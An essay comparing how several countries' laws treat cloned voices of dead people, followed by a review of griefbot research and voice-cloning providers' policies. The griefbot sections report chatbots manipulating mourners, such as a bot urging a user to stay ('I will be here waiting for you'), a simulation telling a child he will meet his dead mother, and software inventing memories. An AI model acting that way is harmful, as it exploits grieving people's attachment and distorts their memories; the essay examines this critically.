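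In December 1999, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that the commercial part of a personality right passes to a dead person's heirs, who can claim damages. The case concerned Marlene Dietrich, who died in 1992. The producer of a musical about her life had licensed her name and picture for merchandise and a special-edition car, and her daughter, Maria Riva, sued. Heirs must exercise the right in line with what the dead person wanted or would presumably have wanted. An American estate that owns a voice as property has no such general duty.

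German law protects a dead person's commercial interests and dignity separately. Heirs hold the commercial right, which the Federal Court of Justice limited to ten years after death in a 2006 case about the actor Klaus Kinski. Close relatives, or someone the dead person appointed, can defend the person's dignity. They can get a court to stop a use but normally can't get money for the insult. This protection has no fixed end. In 1989, 33 years after the painter Emil Nolde died, the same court protected him against forged watercolours with his signature.

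If the pacifist in the recruiting video had been German, any commercial right in his voice would have ended in 2025, ten years after he died and a year before the army used it. German law would still have protected his dignity, and there seems to be a good case that a video contradicting his life's work violated it. But he left no family, so nobody could have sued unless he had appointed someone to do so.

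German judges have extended the general personality right to voices, although the country's statute on portraits covers only pictures. In 1989 a Hamburg appeal court stopped a radio advertisement in which an impressionist imitated Heinz Erhardt, a comedian who had died ten years earlier. In 2025 a Berlin court applied similar reasoning to cloning and ordered a YouTuber to pay for using an AI voice that sounded like Manfred Lehmann, a living dubbing actor. Erhardt's case is the more useful precedent for the dead, and it shows that a German claim doesn't depend on the method of imitation.

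### France: the relatives' own injury

Alain Dorval, who dubbed Sylvester Stallone into French for decades, died in February 2024. In January 2025, ElevenLabs announced that it was recreating his voice for the French version of Stallone's film *Armor*. Dorval's daughter, the government minister Aurore Bergé, objected that she and her mother had agreed only to a test. She said the agreement required the family's final approval before anyone used the result.

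The dispute was about how far the family's permission went, not about disclosure, since the company itself had announced that the voice was synthetic. No court ruled on it. If the family had sued, their agreement with ElevenLabs would probably have helped them more than any right of Dorval's.

French personality rights largely end at death. France's highest civil court ruled in 1999 that only the person concerned can sue over an invasion of their private life, so the right to sue ends when they die. Relatives have to show an injury of their own. They did so in a case the same court decided in 2010, after a magazine published a photograph of a young man that his kidnappers had taken before he was murdered. The court accepted that relatives can oppose the use of a dead person's image if an attack on the person's memory, or on the respect owed to the dead, causes them personal harm.

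The photograph was an extreme case, and a competent dub of an action film is far less extreme. Dorval's widow and daughter could have argued that hearing him speak lines he never recorded was painful, particularly after they had withheld permission. It is hard to predict whether a judge would have treated that as an attack on his memory.

Performers in France also have a moral right to respect for their name and performances. This right has no time limit and passes to their heirs, who can use it to defend the performances and the dead person's memory. But Dorval never performed the lines in *Armor*, so his heirs would have had to argue that a clone distorts the performances it was built from. In a 1982 case about recordings of the late Maria Callas, a Paris court went some way towards protecting the voice itself by describing it as a kind of "sound image". The criminal rule on undisclosed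 AI content would probably not have helped Dorval's family, since ElevenLabs had disclosed the clone.

French law therefore gives the strongest protection where the relatives' pain is greatest. This accounts for complaints like those of bereaved parents, but if a dead person has no grieving relatives, the law recognizes no injury, however badly a producer misuses the voice.

### China: relatives who can sue for the dead

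China's Civil Code, in force since 2021, gives relatives a clearer right to sue. Under Article 994, the spouse, children and parents of a dead person can sue someone who harms the person's name, portrait, reputation, honour, privacy or remains. Other close relatives, such as siblings and grandchildren, can sue only if none of the first group is alive. Because the claim is for harm to the dead person, relatives don't have to prove that they were hurt themselves.

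Article 994 doesn't mention voices, but its list ends with the Chinese equivalent of "and so on". Article 1023 extends the rules on portraits, as far as they fit, to a person's voice. Taken together, the two articles should allow relatives to sue over a cloned voice as they could over a faked photograph. The portrait rules forbid forging someone's likeness by technical means, whether or not anyone is fooled. Qiao Renliang's parents could therefore have relied on them even if the avatar had been clearly labelled.

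The leading case on cloned voices concerns a living person. A voice actor surnamed Yin recorded audio for a media company, which passed the recordings to a software company. The software company used them to build a text-to-speech product, and an app sold the resulting voice to the public. In April 2024 the Beijing Internet Court ruled that the law protects an AI voice if listeners can connect it to a particular person by its timbre, intonation and way of speaking. The court held that the media company's copyright in the recordings didn't entitle it to let others clone the voice, and awarded Yin 250,000 yuan, about $35,000.

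If Yin had died before the app appeared, the same reasoning would have let a widow or parent bring the claim. Under that reasoning, owning hours of a dead presenter's recorded speech would also not entitle a record company or broadcaster to build a clone from it.

The Code sets no fixed term for protection, which in practice lasts as long as a close relative is alive to sue. That could be seventy years if the person leaves a baby, but a person who leaves no close relatives has no protection unless the state counts them as a hero or martyr, in which case prosecutors can act. The Code also doesn't rank the relatives within the first group. If a widow licenses her husband's voice and his mother objects, Article 994 gives both standing but doesn't settle whose view prevails.

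### India and the United Kingdom: little or nothing to inherit

The Bollywood actor Sushant Singh Rajput died in June 2020. His father, Krishna Kishore Singh, sued in the Delhi High Court to halt distribution of *Nyay: The Justice*, a film based on his son's life and death. The court refused in July 2023. It held that Rajput's rights to privacy, publicity and personality ended when he died, so his father had not inherited them and could not enforce them. It also noted that the film drew on information that was already public. The Madras High Court had reasoned similarly in 2021, when a niece of the late politician Jayalalithaa objected to dramatisations of her aunt's life.

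Neither case involved a synthetic voice. The Delhi decision also concerned an interim order, so it isn't final, and a judge might object more to a voice clone than to an actor playing a part. But the reasoning doesn't depend on the medium. In 2024 the Bombay High Court ordered AI companies to stop offering clones of the singer Arijit Singh's voice. If personality rights end at death, anyone could offer those clones again after he dies.

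Britain has never had a general personality right, even for the living. A celebrity whose voice is used in an advertisement usually relies on passing off, a claim against traders who mislead customers about who supplied or endorsed their goods. A dead person's estate can bring this claim only if it has a business reputation of its own. An estate may not be able to rely on trade mark law either. In 1999 the Court of Appeal refused to let Elvis Presley's estate register his name as a trade mark for toiletries, after an objection from Sid Shaw, a London trader who had sold Elvis souvenirs for years without the estate's permission.

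A claim for passing off requires that somebody mislead customers, which clear disclosure would usually prevent. If the dead union leader had been British and an employer cloned his voice for a campaign against the strike, his family would have little legal recourse as long as the employer clearly announced that the voice was AI-generated and unauthorised. They couldn't sue for libel either, because English law doesn't allow claims for defaming the dead.

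British performers have rights in recordings of their performances. These rights cover copies of the recordings, pass to the performer's estate, and generally last for 50 years, or 70 for published sound recordings. Cloning a dead actor's voice probably involves copying recordings, so an estate might have a claim over that copying if it took place in Britain. However, the new speech isn't a copy of anything the actor performed.

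In a consultation opened in December 2024, the UK government asked whether the law protects people adequately against digital replicas. Actors have also sought protections by contract that the law doesn't give them. A year later, 99 per cent of those voting in an indicative ballot of the performers' union Equity were prepared to refuse digital scanning on set to win better terms on AI. This gives working actors a strong bargaining position, but it doesn't help protect the voices of dead actors, who can't refuse and whose old recordings are enough to synthesise a voice without a scan.

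### Denmark and Cyprus: a fixed term for everyone

Denmark has not yet given its citizens copyright in their own faces and voices, though it is often described as having done so. In June 2025 the government and several other parties agreed to ban the sharing of realistic digital imitations without consent, according to the Danish Ministry of Culture. The first draft, Folketinget's *Forslag til Lov om ændring af lov om ophavsret*, had a start date of 31 March 2026, which the next version, the *Draft act amending the Copyright Act*, moved to 1 July. The culture minister, Zenia Stampe, introduced a bill in parliament only on 8 October 2026 and hopes it will take effect at the turn of the year, according to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026).

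The delay was connected to objections from the European Commission. In *EU asks Denmark to revise deepfake draft law*, Preiss (2026) reports that the Commission thought the draft risked breaching EU rules, expanding platforms' liability and being inconsistent with the AI Act. It also questioned whether intellectual property law was the right tool. The wording may therefore still differ from the draft the Commission criticised, but that draft shows what Denmark has been trying to do.

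The Danish proposal would forbid anyone to make a realistic digital imitation of a person's physical characteristics available to the public without that person's consent, until 50 years after the year of death. The ministry's notes list voice as one of these characteristics, and a voice alone is enough if people could confuse the imitation with the real person. The protection would apply regardless of fame or nationality, so the American actor Gene Wilder, who died in 2016, would be protected in Denmark until the end of 2066.

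A second rule would protect performers against imitations of their performances for the same period, but only if they were citizens or residents of the European Economic Area. The notes give the example of an author reading a book aloud. A clone imitating that reading would fall under this rule, while a clone of the author chatting in a television interview would fall under the general rule.

Whoever publishes the imitation would have to prove consent, which would end the common practice of taking the uploader's word for it. People could withdraw their consent at any time, but only for future publication. Breaking the general rule wouldn't be a crime, but a court could award compensation and order the clip's removal. Playing a cloned voice to guests at a private party would remain legal.

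The ministry chose 50 years as a compromise. It thought that an imitation soon after a death could offend the surviving relatives, but that permanent protection would restrict free expression too much. It considered 50 years long enough to keep fakes from doing significant damage to the historical record. But the general rule requires the consent of "the person being imitated" and doesn't name anyone who can give it once that person is dead. The rule for performers is clearer because it borrows copyright's provisions on inheritance. Under the general rule, the plumber's children might be able to consent to an imitation of him, or nobody might be able to until the 50 years are over.

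The draft is also much more lenient toward labelled imitations than its reputation suggests. It covers only realistic imitations, which it defines as those likely to be confused with the real person. According to the ministry's notes, an imitation clearly labelled as digitally generated will not readily cause such confusion. A clear label would therefore take most cloned voices outside the ban, even without consent. Under this reading, Denmark would allow the army to publish its captioned video of the pacifist.

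That is hard to reconcile with the ministry's concern for surviving relatives, who may find a labelled clone just as offensive as an unlabelled one. Stampe described a similar reaction to B.T. after someone turned a photograph from her profile into a video in which she appeared to speak. She said the video may well have had the word "satire" at the end, but she still found it deeply intrusive to see her own face and body manipulated.

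Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026) reports that the bill also exempts satire, parody and political or social criticism from the ban, unless the result is misinformation that seriously endangers others. One of the ministry's examples is a fake police chief urging people to take the law into their own hands. In its notes, the ministry sensibly adds that both the picture and the soundtrack should make clear that a video is a caricature, because people often watch videos with the sound off or listen without looking.

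Denmark's main aim is to get clips taken down. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), the law would give people a legal basis for using the removal procedures in the EU's Digital Services Act. Anyone who found an unauthorised imitation could report it to a platform as illegal content, according to the European Commission's IP Helpdesk (2026). Without such a law, a relative who complains about a cloned voice may have to persuade the platform that a more general rule applies.

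Cyprus legislated before Denmark. In March 2026, its parliament copied the main features of the Danish proposal without public consultation or parliamentary debate, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Identity in the Age of Synthetic Doubles*. The Cypriot law explicitly covers voice, requires express consent and adds criminal penalties, and its protection lasts for 50 years after death. Cyprus previously had no general right to one's own image.

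A label is probably a weaker defence in Cyprus than it would be in Denmark. The Cypriot law takes its definition of a deepfake from the AI Act, whose labelling duty would make little sense if a label stopped something from being a deepfake. A defendant could still argue that a labelled imitation falls outside the definition, which covers only content that falsely appears authentic, and no court seems to have decided the question. There is little doubt in Cyprus that "existing persons" includes the dead, since the law protects them for 50 years after death.

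The law leaves open whether people can license or transfer the right, and Wolters Kluwer warns that an estate may license a dead celebrity in ways the person never authorised. The copyright scholar Bernt Hugenholtz objects more fundamentally to putting voices under intellectual property, which exists so that people can trade in rights. The subtitle of Wolters Kluwer's *Deepfake Bills in Denmark and the Netherlands* summarises his objection as "Right idea, wrong legal framework". He argues that this approach presents deepfakes as "a new licensing opportunity" when the concern was supposed to be dignity.

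He has a point, but German law suggests that the two can coexist. Riva could sell licences to her mother's image for ten years, and protection of her mother's dignity limited what anyone could do with it during that time and afterwards. Neither the Danish draft nor the Cypriot law has a comparable protection for dignity, so if whoever controls a dead person's voice agrees to a degrading use, nobody else can object under these rules.

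### Why data protection law doesn't help

A recording of an identifiable person's voice is personal data, and a clone of that voice usually is too. A living European who finds a clone of their voice online can often demand its deletion under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The GDPR doesn't give families the same right over a dead relative's voice, because its preamble states that it doesn't apply to the personal data of deceased persons. British data protection law also covers only living people.

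The GDPR excludes people who have died because the rights it gives depend on someone making decisions. People can choose to see, correct or erase their data, and can consent to its use or refuse, but the regulation doesn't appoint anyone to make these decisions for the dead.

EU member states may extend data protection to the dead, and a few have. Denmark applies its data protection rules for ten years after death. France lets people leave instructions for their data, and Italy allows relatives to exercise some rights for family reasons that deserve protection. A daughter in Denmark might therefore already have a claim over a clone of her father's voice if he died in 2020, while in Germany she would have to rely on the courts' rules about dignity.

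Living people in the same recordings keep their own rights. If someone builds a griefbot of a dead man from forty years of home videos, the training material probably includes his widow's voice and private conversations. She can object to the use of her own data, which may in practice stop the project. But her objection protects only her own privacy, so the project could continue if a technician cut her out of the recordings.

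### A clip that crosses borders

Suppose a London agency makes an insurance advertisement using the cloned voice of a German actress who died in 2010. The agency clearly labels the voice as AI-generated but doesn't ask her son for permission. Within a day, people in all these countries can hear the advertisement.

The son has little chance in Britain, because the label defeats the obvious claim. His commercial right in Germany expired in 2020, though he could still argue, as in the Erhardt case, that the advertisement violates her personality. In France he would have to show that it hurt him personally. The Danish draft would protect her voice until the end of 2060, but its ban probably would not cover the clip because of the label. He would have a good case in China if the agency published the clip there, and very likely a good one in Cyprus. In India he would probably have inherited no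 enforceable right.

Which country's law applies depends partly on where the claimant sues and what kind of right he claims. In cross-border disputes about intellectual property, the EU's common rules apply the law of the country where the claimant seeks protection. Those rules exclude violations of personality rights, so national courts use their own rules to choose the law in such cases. Cyprus put its new right in a copyright statute, which may bring it under the common rules, but a judge could decide that it is a personality right. Denmark has opted out of the EU regulation, and its draft refers to the general rules on choice of law.

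The son may do best to sue in the most favourable country, and Wolters Kluwer warns that differing national laws encourage this. Winning in Cyprus might not achieve much, though, because the London agency may have no office or money there, and a platform could comply by blocking the clip only for users in Cyprus. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2019 that EU law doesn't prevent a national court from ordering a platform to remove illegal content worldwide. But a judge would need a good reason to impose a Cypriot rule on listeners in Britain, where the clip is lawful.

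Disclosure is easier to require across borders than permission. The AI Act's labelling duty also applies to a professional user outside the EU if the AI system's output is used inside it, so the London agency would need a label for its European audience. One label can meet several countries' requirements at once, whereas permission has to come from whoever each country recognises as entitled to give it, which may be an heir in one place and nobody in another. This is a sound practical reason to make disclosure the minimum everywhere, but disclosure would not resolve the son's complaint that nobody had asked him.

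The table compares the seven countries. The Danish row describes the draft that the ministry sent to the European Commission.

| Country | What the law protects | Who can act | How long after death | Is voice named? | Is a label a defence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Dignity and commercial value | Relatives or an appointed person for dignity; heirs for commercial value | No fixed term for dignity; 10 years for commercial value | No, but courts protect it | No, though it may reduce the distortion |
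| France | Relatives' own feelings; performers' moral rights | Relatives who suffer personal harm; performers' heirs | No fixed term | In the criminal rule on AI content, but not in the civil rules on the dead | Only against the criminal charge |
| China | The dead person's portrait, reputation, privacy and similar interests | Spouse, children and parents, then other close relatives | As long as a close relative is alive | Yes, through the portrait rules | No |
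| India | Nothing inheritable, according to the Rajput ruling | Nobody | None | No | Not needed |
| United Kingdom | Business reputation; recordings of performances | An estate with a business reputation or performers' rights | No fixed term for reputation; usually 50 or 70 years for recordings | No | Usually, against passing off |
| Denmark (draft) | Physical characteristics and performances | Performers' heirs; unclear for everyone else | 50 years | In the ministry's notes | In most cases |
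| Cyprus | Physical characteristics and performances | Unclear | 50 years | Yes | Probably not |

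## Mourners who know the voice is synthetic

A woman who uploads her dead mother's voicemails and pays for a voice that answers her questions knows that the voice is synthetic, so nobody has deceived her. If disclosure is an adequate safeguard, she needs no other protection. Whether that's right depends on how these conversations affect people who never mistake the simulation for the person.

### Continuing bonds and prolonged grief

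Many grief therapists used to expect mourners to detach from the dead and move on. In 1996 Dennis Klass, Phyllis Silverman and Steven Nickman published a book arguing that keeping up a relationship with a dead person, which they called "continuing bonds", is part of healthy grief. People do this by talking at a graveside, keeping a sweater, or asking themselves what their father would have advised. Spitale and Germani cite a finding that nearly 96 per cent of people maintain such bonds in some form.

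Most people adapt to a loss without treatment, according to *Grief, bereavement and prolonged grief disorder* (2025). People with prolonged grief disorder instead yearn intensely for the dead person for more than six months or a year, depending on the definition, and have trouble getting through ordinary life. *Exploring public perceptions of artificial intelligence in bereavement support* reports that about 10 per cent of people develop the disorder after a natural death, but 49 per cent after an accident, suicide or violent death. *The efficacy of psychotherapeutic interventions for prolonged grief disorder* (2025) gives estimates ranging from 9.8 to 34.3 per cent for bereaved groups.

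A voice that answers could support a healthy bond with the dead. Scientific American reports that Robert Neimeyer, a therapist and professor at the University of Memphis, sometimes asks patients to imagine a dead relative sitting beside them, healed of the pain they had in life and ready to talk. A griefbot can speak as the relative in that conversation. A man who never made up with his father could hear a plausible apology and might then stop dwelling on the quarrel.

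The same voice could also prolong grief. Neimeyer's patient has a therapist in the room and a session that ends, while a griefbot is available at any hour. If a widow turns to it whenever she misses her husband, the relief may keep her from getting used to his absence. She and the man with the unfinished quarrel could use the same product with the same label.

### Joshua Barbeau and Project December

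Joshua Barbeau, a Canadian freelance writer, became attached to a simulation of his dead fiancée, Jessica Pereira, without ever believing it was her. She had died of a rare liver disease in December 2012, at 23. In September 2020 Barbeau simulated her as a text chatbot on Project December, a website that the game designer Jason Rohrer had built on OpenAI's language models.

*The Jessica Simulation*, Jason Fagone's article in the San Francisco Chronicle, describes how Barbeau paid $5 for an account, pasted in a sample of Jessica's old messages and spent an hour writing a short introduction. The introduction included the date of her death and described the conversation as one between him and "Jessica's ghost", so he had in effect written his own disclosure.

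Barbeau's first conversation with the simulation of Jessica lasted ten hours. He cried, and fell asleep beside the computer. In an annotated version of the last chapter of *The Simulation of Jessica*, Fagone (2021) explains that Barbeau was always "conscious that he was using it to play a trick on himself".

Barbeau became attached to the bot even though he knew it was synthetic. Rohrer had given every bot a limited lifespan to control his costs, and the first conversation used up 45 per cent of the Jessica bot's. Barbeau could have bought credits for a new version, but he thought that would "cheapen the whole thing". He also didn't want to watch something with her name die in a browser window, so he rationed their conversations. By March 2021 the bot had a third of its life left, and on most days he found he didn't need it.

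By then he felt calmer and less guilty about outliving Pereira, and he partly credited the simulation. He might have recovered anyway, although the guilt had lasted eight years and faded within months of the first chat. Pereira's mother was glad if it comforted him but didn't want to talk to it herself. Pereira's sister Amanda wondered whether people who lost access to such a bot would have to grieve again.

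### Studies of griefbot users

There is little research on griefbot users, and most of it is about text. *The "Conversation" about Loss* (Xygkou, Siriaraya and colleagues, 2023), the earliest of three interview studies, is based on interviews with ten mourners who had used chatbots, nine of them men. Five had simulated the person they lost, and the others had mainly used a chatbot as a friend or partner. None described using a cloned voice.

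Most of the mourners in the group found the simulations helpful. One man, who had never been close to his father, used Project December to have the conversation they had missed. He called it "strangely therapeutic" and said he knew it was a simulation. The only woman in the group, who had simulated her father, valued being able to repeat herself without wearing out her friends, but said that talking to friends and family worked better.

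The makers of Project December and of Replika, a companion chatbot, helped recruit the study's ten participants, and the researchers found nobody who had failed to connect with a chatbot. The study is therefore evidence that griefbots help some mourners, but it can't be used to estimate how many. Most of the ten stopped within a year, according to Undark (2024), and Xygkou described their use as a transitional stage. This is evidence against the fear that every user will stay attached to a simulation for life.

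*Designing Conversations with the Dead* (Manning, Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) reports a study that observed people using griefbots rather than relying on their recollections of using them. Sixteen adults, aged 22 to 50, each exchanged typed messages with two simulations of the same dead relative or friend, spending about 20 minutes with each simulation. One wrote as the dead person, and the other wrote about the person, like a family archivist. Behind the scenes, a researcher pasted the messages into ChatGPT and checked each reply before sending it, which took 60 to 90 seconds. The participants knew they were using a simulation and had met the researcher beforehand.

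Most participants preferred the version that wrote as the dead person. One woman thanked her grandmother for keeping a childhood promise to visit after death, and asked her to come again. Another participant said, "To hear that in her voice, that's crazy!", although the simulation had produced only text. Mourners apparently supply much of the voice themselves. They forgave factual errors more easily than wording that was out of character. According to CU Boulder's *If you could chat with an AI ghost*, one man lost the feeling of talking to his stepfather and nearly ended the session because the simulation greeted him as "champ", a word his stepfather would never have used.

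CU Boulder also reports that all the participants would use the technology again, but almost all feared what it would do to their grieving relatives. One woman thought her brother could become addicted to looking for an explanation of a death because "no answer would ever be enough". This fear may be a bias, since people often assume that others are more easily influenced than they are, or it may be accurate, since people who volunteer for such a study are probably coping better than the relatives they worry about. The study had two short chats and no follow-up, so we can't tell which.

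Only the third study covers long-term use and cloned voices. For *Remember You*, Li and Lan (2026) interviewed 26 people in China who had used griefbots for between one month and two years. Some typed and some talked, and at least two had cloned the dead person's voice from recordings. Most reported relief. One described her simulated grandmother as a crutch. Another had felt guilty for thinking her suffering grandmother might be better off dead. She called the simulation and felt forgiven, and told the researchers, "I know it is not real".

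Long use also seemed to change what people remembered. One woman admitted she was gradually forgetting how stern her father had been. The woman with the crutch, who used a cloned voice, showed her simulated grandmother an old photograph. The software produced a story about a windy day when the woman had refused to wear her scarf and wrapped it around her grandmother's neck instead. She had no memory of this and couldn't decide whether she had forgotten it or the software had made it up.

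That is a problem for the third premise, that knowing a voice is synthetic removes its influence. She knew that a machine had produced the scarf story, but she couldn't tell from that whether the events had happened. This isn't quite continued influence, because nobody had told her that the story was false.

Li and Lan recruited only people who had used a griefbot for at least a month, so their study leaves out anyone who found it upsetting and stopped after a day. There seems to be no clinical trial of a griefbot, and no study that measured users' grief before they started and again a year later. *Digital grief technology to support bereavement* (Soh, Goh and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 30 articles and found reductions in grief and depression, but the articles covered online therapy, support groups and memorials as well as griefbots. By contrast, individual psychotherapy for grief has moderately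 strong support in a review of 169 randomised trials, summarised in epocrates' *Evidence supports psychotherapy for grief relief, but gaps remain* (2026).

Manning's laboratory has started a study with mental health professionals. Aarhus University's *Conversations with the dead* describes a Danish project that aims to produce ethical guidelines for griefbots.

### Reasons for restriction

Users themselves often bring up the risk of dependence. One of Manning and colleagues' participants imagined using the simulation for months and said, "I don't know if I would like the person I would become". Li and Lan found that users became uneasy when the griefbot seemed to be taking the place of living people. Neither study measured whether anyone became dependent.

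Charging mourners monthly could make dependence more likely, because the company loses revenue when a mourner feels well enough to stop. If she pays once, as Michael Bommer's family did, the company earns nothing extra when she talks to the voice every night. Spitale and Germani imagine a firm that builds a simulation of someone's grandfather without being asked, then offers it to the family for $9.99 a month. They borrow a comparison with theme parks, which photograph people on a ride and try to sell them the picture at the exit.

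A company that wanted to keep such a customer could have the voice ask her not to go. Something similar happened in Project December without anyone designing it. When Barbeau signed off after the first night, the language model produced a loving goodbye that ended, "I will be here waiting for you." A subscriber who heard a line like that in a cloned voice would find it hard to leave. In *Generative Ghosts* (2024), Morris and Brubaker warn against manipulative design and suggest that simulations of the dead should perhaps never start a conversation. They also describe a Chinese company, Super Brain, whose replicas of dead people can phone or video-call their families.

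Advertising is another way to make money from grief. *AI ‘Deadbots’ Could Be Used to Advertise Products Soon* (Jackson, 2025) reports that Alex Quinn, who runs the parent company of the griefbot firm StoryFile, told NPR that advertisements spoken by a simulated dead person would put him off as a customer. But he was "absolutely interested" in commercial breaks during conversations and in selling data from those conversations to advertisers. The data could be very revealing, since some of the people Xygkou and colleagues interviewed told chatbots things they were afraid to tell other people.

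If a simulated mother recommended a brand of insurance, her daughter would know the voice was synthetic and might well know the insurer had paid. She might still find the recommendation harder to refuse than a banner advertisement, because she has spent her life taking advice from her mother. Labelling the voice as synthetic and the recommendation as sponsored would make the advertisement honest, but it wouldn't stop the company from using her attachment to sell her insurance.

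Disclosure may not be complete with young children. A child who can still video-call her mother may insist that her mother is alive, whatever adults tell her. Much depends on who else is there. A software engineer interviewed by Xygkou and colleagues let his daughter talk to a simulation of the grandfather she had never met on special days, and answered her questions afterwards. Manning, who lost his sister in childhood, told CU Boulder that he found it "very scary" to imagine himself at 11, alone at night with a chatbot replying as her. Even for ordinary grief treatment, only 15 of the 169 trials involved children.

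Finally, a company can take the simulation away. According to Spitale and Germani, OpenAI temporarily cut off Project December's access to GPT-3, the model behind Barbeau's chatbot, because of concerns about imitating real people without their consent. That protected the people being imitated, but mourners could have lost a simulation they relied on. An update can be upsetting too. One man was already using Replika when his stepfather died, and he talked to it about his grief. He said it later began to act as if it were angry with him, and he never found out why. It would presumably have hurt more if the chatbot had been simulating his stepfather.

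### Autonomy and the missing evidence of harm

Adults are normally free to grieve as they like. They can visit mediums, leave a bedroom untouched for decades or write to the dead every birthday without having to prove that it is good for them. The philosopher Nora Freya Lindemann argues that griefbots should count as experimental therapeutic devices, so makers would have to show that the griefbots are safe and effective before wide use. This makes sense for a company that promises to treat grief, but it is a lot to ask of a son who wants to hear his father read the football results.

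The existing studies contain many reports of comfort and no sign of widespread harm. But they would probably have missed much of any harm, because prolonged grief cannot be diagnosed until at least six months after a death, and people who are doing badly are less likely to answer a researcher's advertisement. The reports of comfort may also overstate the benefit of griefbots, since most grief eases with time and some of these mourners would have felt better without one.

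When the evidence is this thin, the burden a restriction places on mourners matters, which makes the case for regulating companies much stronger than the case for restricting mourners. A ban on adult use would take away a comfort that many users report, to prevent a harm that nobody has measured. Mourners would lose almost nothing from a ban on unrequested calls or on advertising in the dead person's voice, because hardly anyone buys a simulation for those features.

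### Whether repeated reminders help

An obvious precaution is to keep reminding mourners that the voice is synthetic. No study seems to have compared frequent reminders with none, but some existing findings are relevant.

In Manning and colleagues' third-person version, the software wrote about the dead person and never as them, so almost every sentence reminded participants that they weren't talking to the deceased. Participants often addressed it as "grandma" or "grandpa" anyway. One man found it uncomfortable when a stranger claimed to represent his grandfather, while another participant preferred this version because it "felt less like impersonating". Constant reminders therefore suit some mourners and bother others, and they don't reliably stop people from treating the software as the person who died.

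Mistakes by the software also remind users that they are talking to software. Li and Lan found that an illogical answer could break the mood and make users think again about what they were doing. But people can explain mistakes away. One man blamed his simulated uncle's memory lapses on old age. When Barbeau's chatbot invented a nickname he had never used, the mistake reminded him of Pereira's confusion in her final illness.

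A reminder that the voice is synthetic can even strengthen a mourner's attachment to it. One simulated grandmother said she wanted to hug her granddaughter, then apologised that she could only do so "in emptiness". The apology accurately acknowledged that she had no body, and it moved the granddaughter so much that she apologised in return. Companies that use reminders should probably deliver them from outside the character, as plain text or in a different voice.

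A mourner who made the voice herself doesn't need to be told that it is AI. Disclosure could also be cruel if it interrupts a man apologising to his dead brother. A prompt to take a break after an hour would at least address dependence, which is a more likely problem for these mourners than deception.

The woman with the scarf story already knew that the voice was synthetic, but she didn't know whether the story came from something she had supplied or from the model. Source disclosure could have made this clear. The software could mark any claim about the past that it can't trace to a recording, message or photograph. Li and Lan similarly call for work on how to signpost generated memories.

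Another solution is for services to generate less. King's College London's *Can you really talk to the dead using AI* describes trials of several services, some of which work like a searchable archive of a person's own stories, while others generate new conversation. An archive is less responsive, but it can't invent details.

### Consent, age limits and ending the service

Tomasz Hollanek and Katarzyna Nowaczyk-Basińska, ethicists at the University of Cambridge, made the best-known proposals for protecting griefbot users. Popular Science and other outlets covered their warning about "digital hauntings". Their 2024 paper, *Griefbots, Deadbots, Postmortem Avatars*, tests its proposals on three invented companies.

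Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska describe a scenario in which a parent secretly pays for a twenty-year subscription to a simulation of himself, as a gift to his adult children. After he dies, one of them ignores it and gets a stream of messages in his style. Another talks to it until she is exhausted but can't have it switched off, because the contract was his. They therefore propose requiring consent from both the dead person and anyone who will interact with the simulation. Spitale and Germani would accept permission from the next of kin as a minimum if the dead person gave none.

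The second half of that rule is more original, because most arguments about consent concern the person whose voice is copied. The children in this story never asked for the voice. Their father fully consented and they know the messages are synthetic, but they still need a way to refuse them. For the same reason, agreeing to start shouldn't commit anyone to continuing, and a daughter who enjoyed the voice in the first month should be able to stop in the second.

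"Griefbots, Deadbots, Postmortem Avatars" also recommends limiting griefbots to adults. In its example, a dying mother leaves a simulation of herself for her eight-year-old son. It helps at first, but then starts suggesting that he will soon meet her in person. An adults-only rule would prevent this, but it would also rule out the engineer's supervised conversations with his daughter. It would be hard to enforce at home, where a child can pick up a parent's phone. Its most useful effect would probably be to stop companies from marketing simulated parents to children.

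Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska's third invented company puts advertisements into a simulated grandmother's conversation once the free premium trial ends. Her granddaughter comes to feel that she has disrespected her grandmother and wants to stop using the service, but deleting an account seems a poor way to say goodbye. The two researchers want companies to have procedures for retiring a griefbot with dignity, possibly with a ceremony such as a digital funeral.

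A farewell ceremony could help people who dread switching the voice off. But a company that charges monthly could use the ceremony to discourage cancellation, for example by having a grandmother's voice ask her granddaughter whether she is sure. The ceremony should be optional, and mourners should be able to cancel without hearing the voice again. A company that goes bankrupt may not be able to arrange a farewell, so users would need a chance to save their recordings and conversations beforehand. Most of the 93 services that Shi and DiFranzo audited explained little about exporting or deleting data.

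Not everyone wants a formal ending. Barbeau knew that his chatbot would shut down with an on-screen announcement of its death, and he made sure he never saw it. In the March conversation that closes Fagone's account, he typed goodnight after about 20 minutes, with a third of the chatbot's lifespan left.

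## What AI providers and platforms allow, and what they should allow

In practice, companies make many of the decisions about dead people's voices, because a family can rarely wait for a court when a clip is already spreading. Voice-cloning providers decide whose voices their customers may copy, and platforms decide which clips stay up. A provider receives the original recordings but may never learn where the cloned audio will appear. Platforms usually have no record of who agreed to the clips they host.

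### Voice-cloning providers

ElevenLabs sells two kinds of voice clone to the public. One of them, the professional clone, requires between half an hour and three hours of recordings, and customers must verify that the voice is their own. ElevenLabs' *Can I create a Professional Voice Clone of someone else's voice?* rules out professional clones of anyone else's voice, even with that person's consent. People who want to share their voice must make the clone on their own account and send a private link.

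A dying man can therefore clone his voice and send his wife the link, but she can't clone it for him a week after the funeral, even if he left a signed letter asking her to. He may have trouble passing the verification if illness has weakened his voice, because ElevenLabs advises customers to speak in a tone and delivery similar to their recordings. Customers who fail can try again after 24 hours or ask for help. ElevenLabs says nobody can export a finished clone, so his wife would lose the voice if the company closed.

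An instant clone needs only a minute or two of audio, which most families have. According to ElevenLabs' *What is Voice Cloning?*, customers may clone another person's voice only with that person's permission, and the company verifies identity before it processes voice samples. This check may identify who is making the clone, but it can't establish whether a dead person agreed to it. A widow with a few voicemails could make an instant clone of her husband's voice, but on a plain reading she would break the rule unless he had given permission while alive.

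For famous people, ElevenLabs accepts an estate's permission instead. Its Iconic Marketplace offers the voices of Judy Garland, John Wayne, Maya Angelou and Thomas Edison, alongside those of living actors such as Michael Caine. A customer describes a project, and the rights holder approves or refuses it. ElevenLabs' *Text to Speech with famous voices, officially licensed* lists advertising among the possible uses. The Decoder's *ElevenLabs opens a marketplace for iconic AI voices* reports that the company calls this a "consent-based, performer-first approach", but Edison died in 1931, so the consent for his voice comes from the rights holder.

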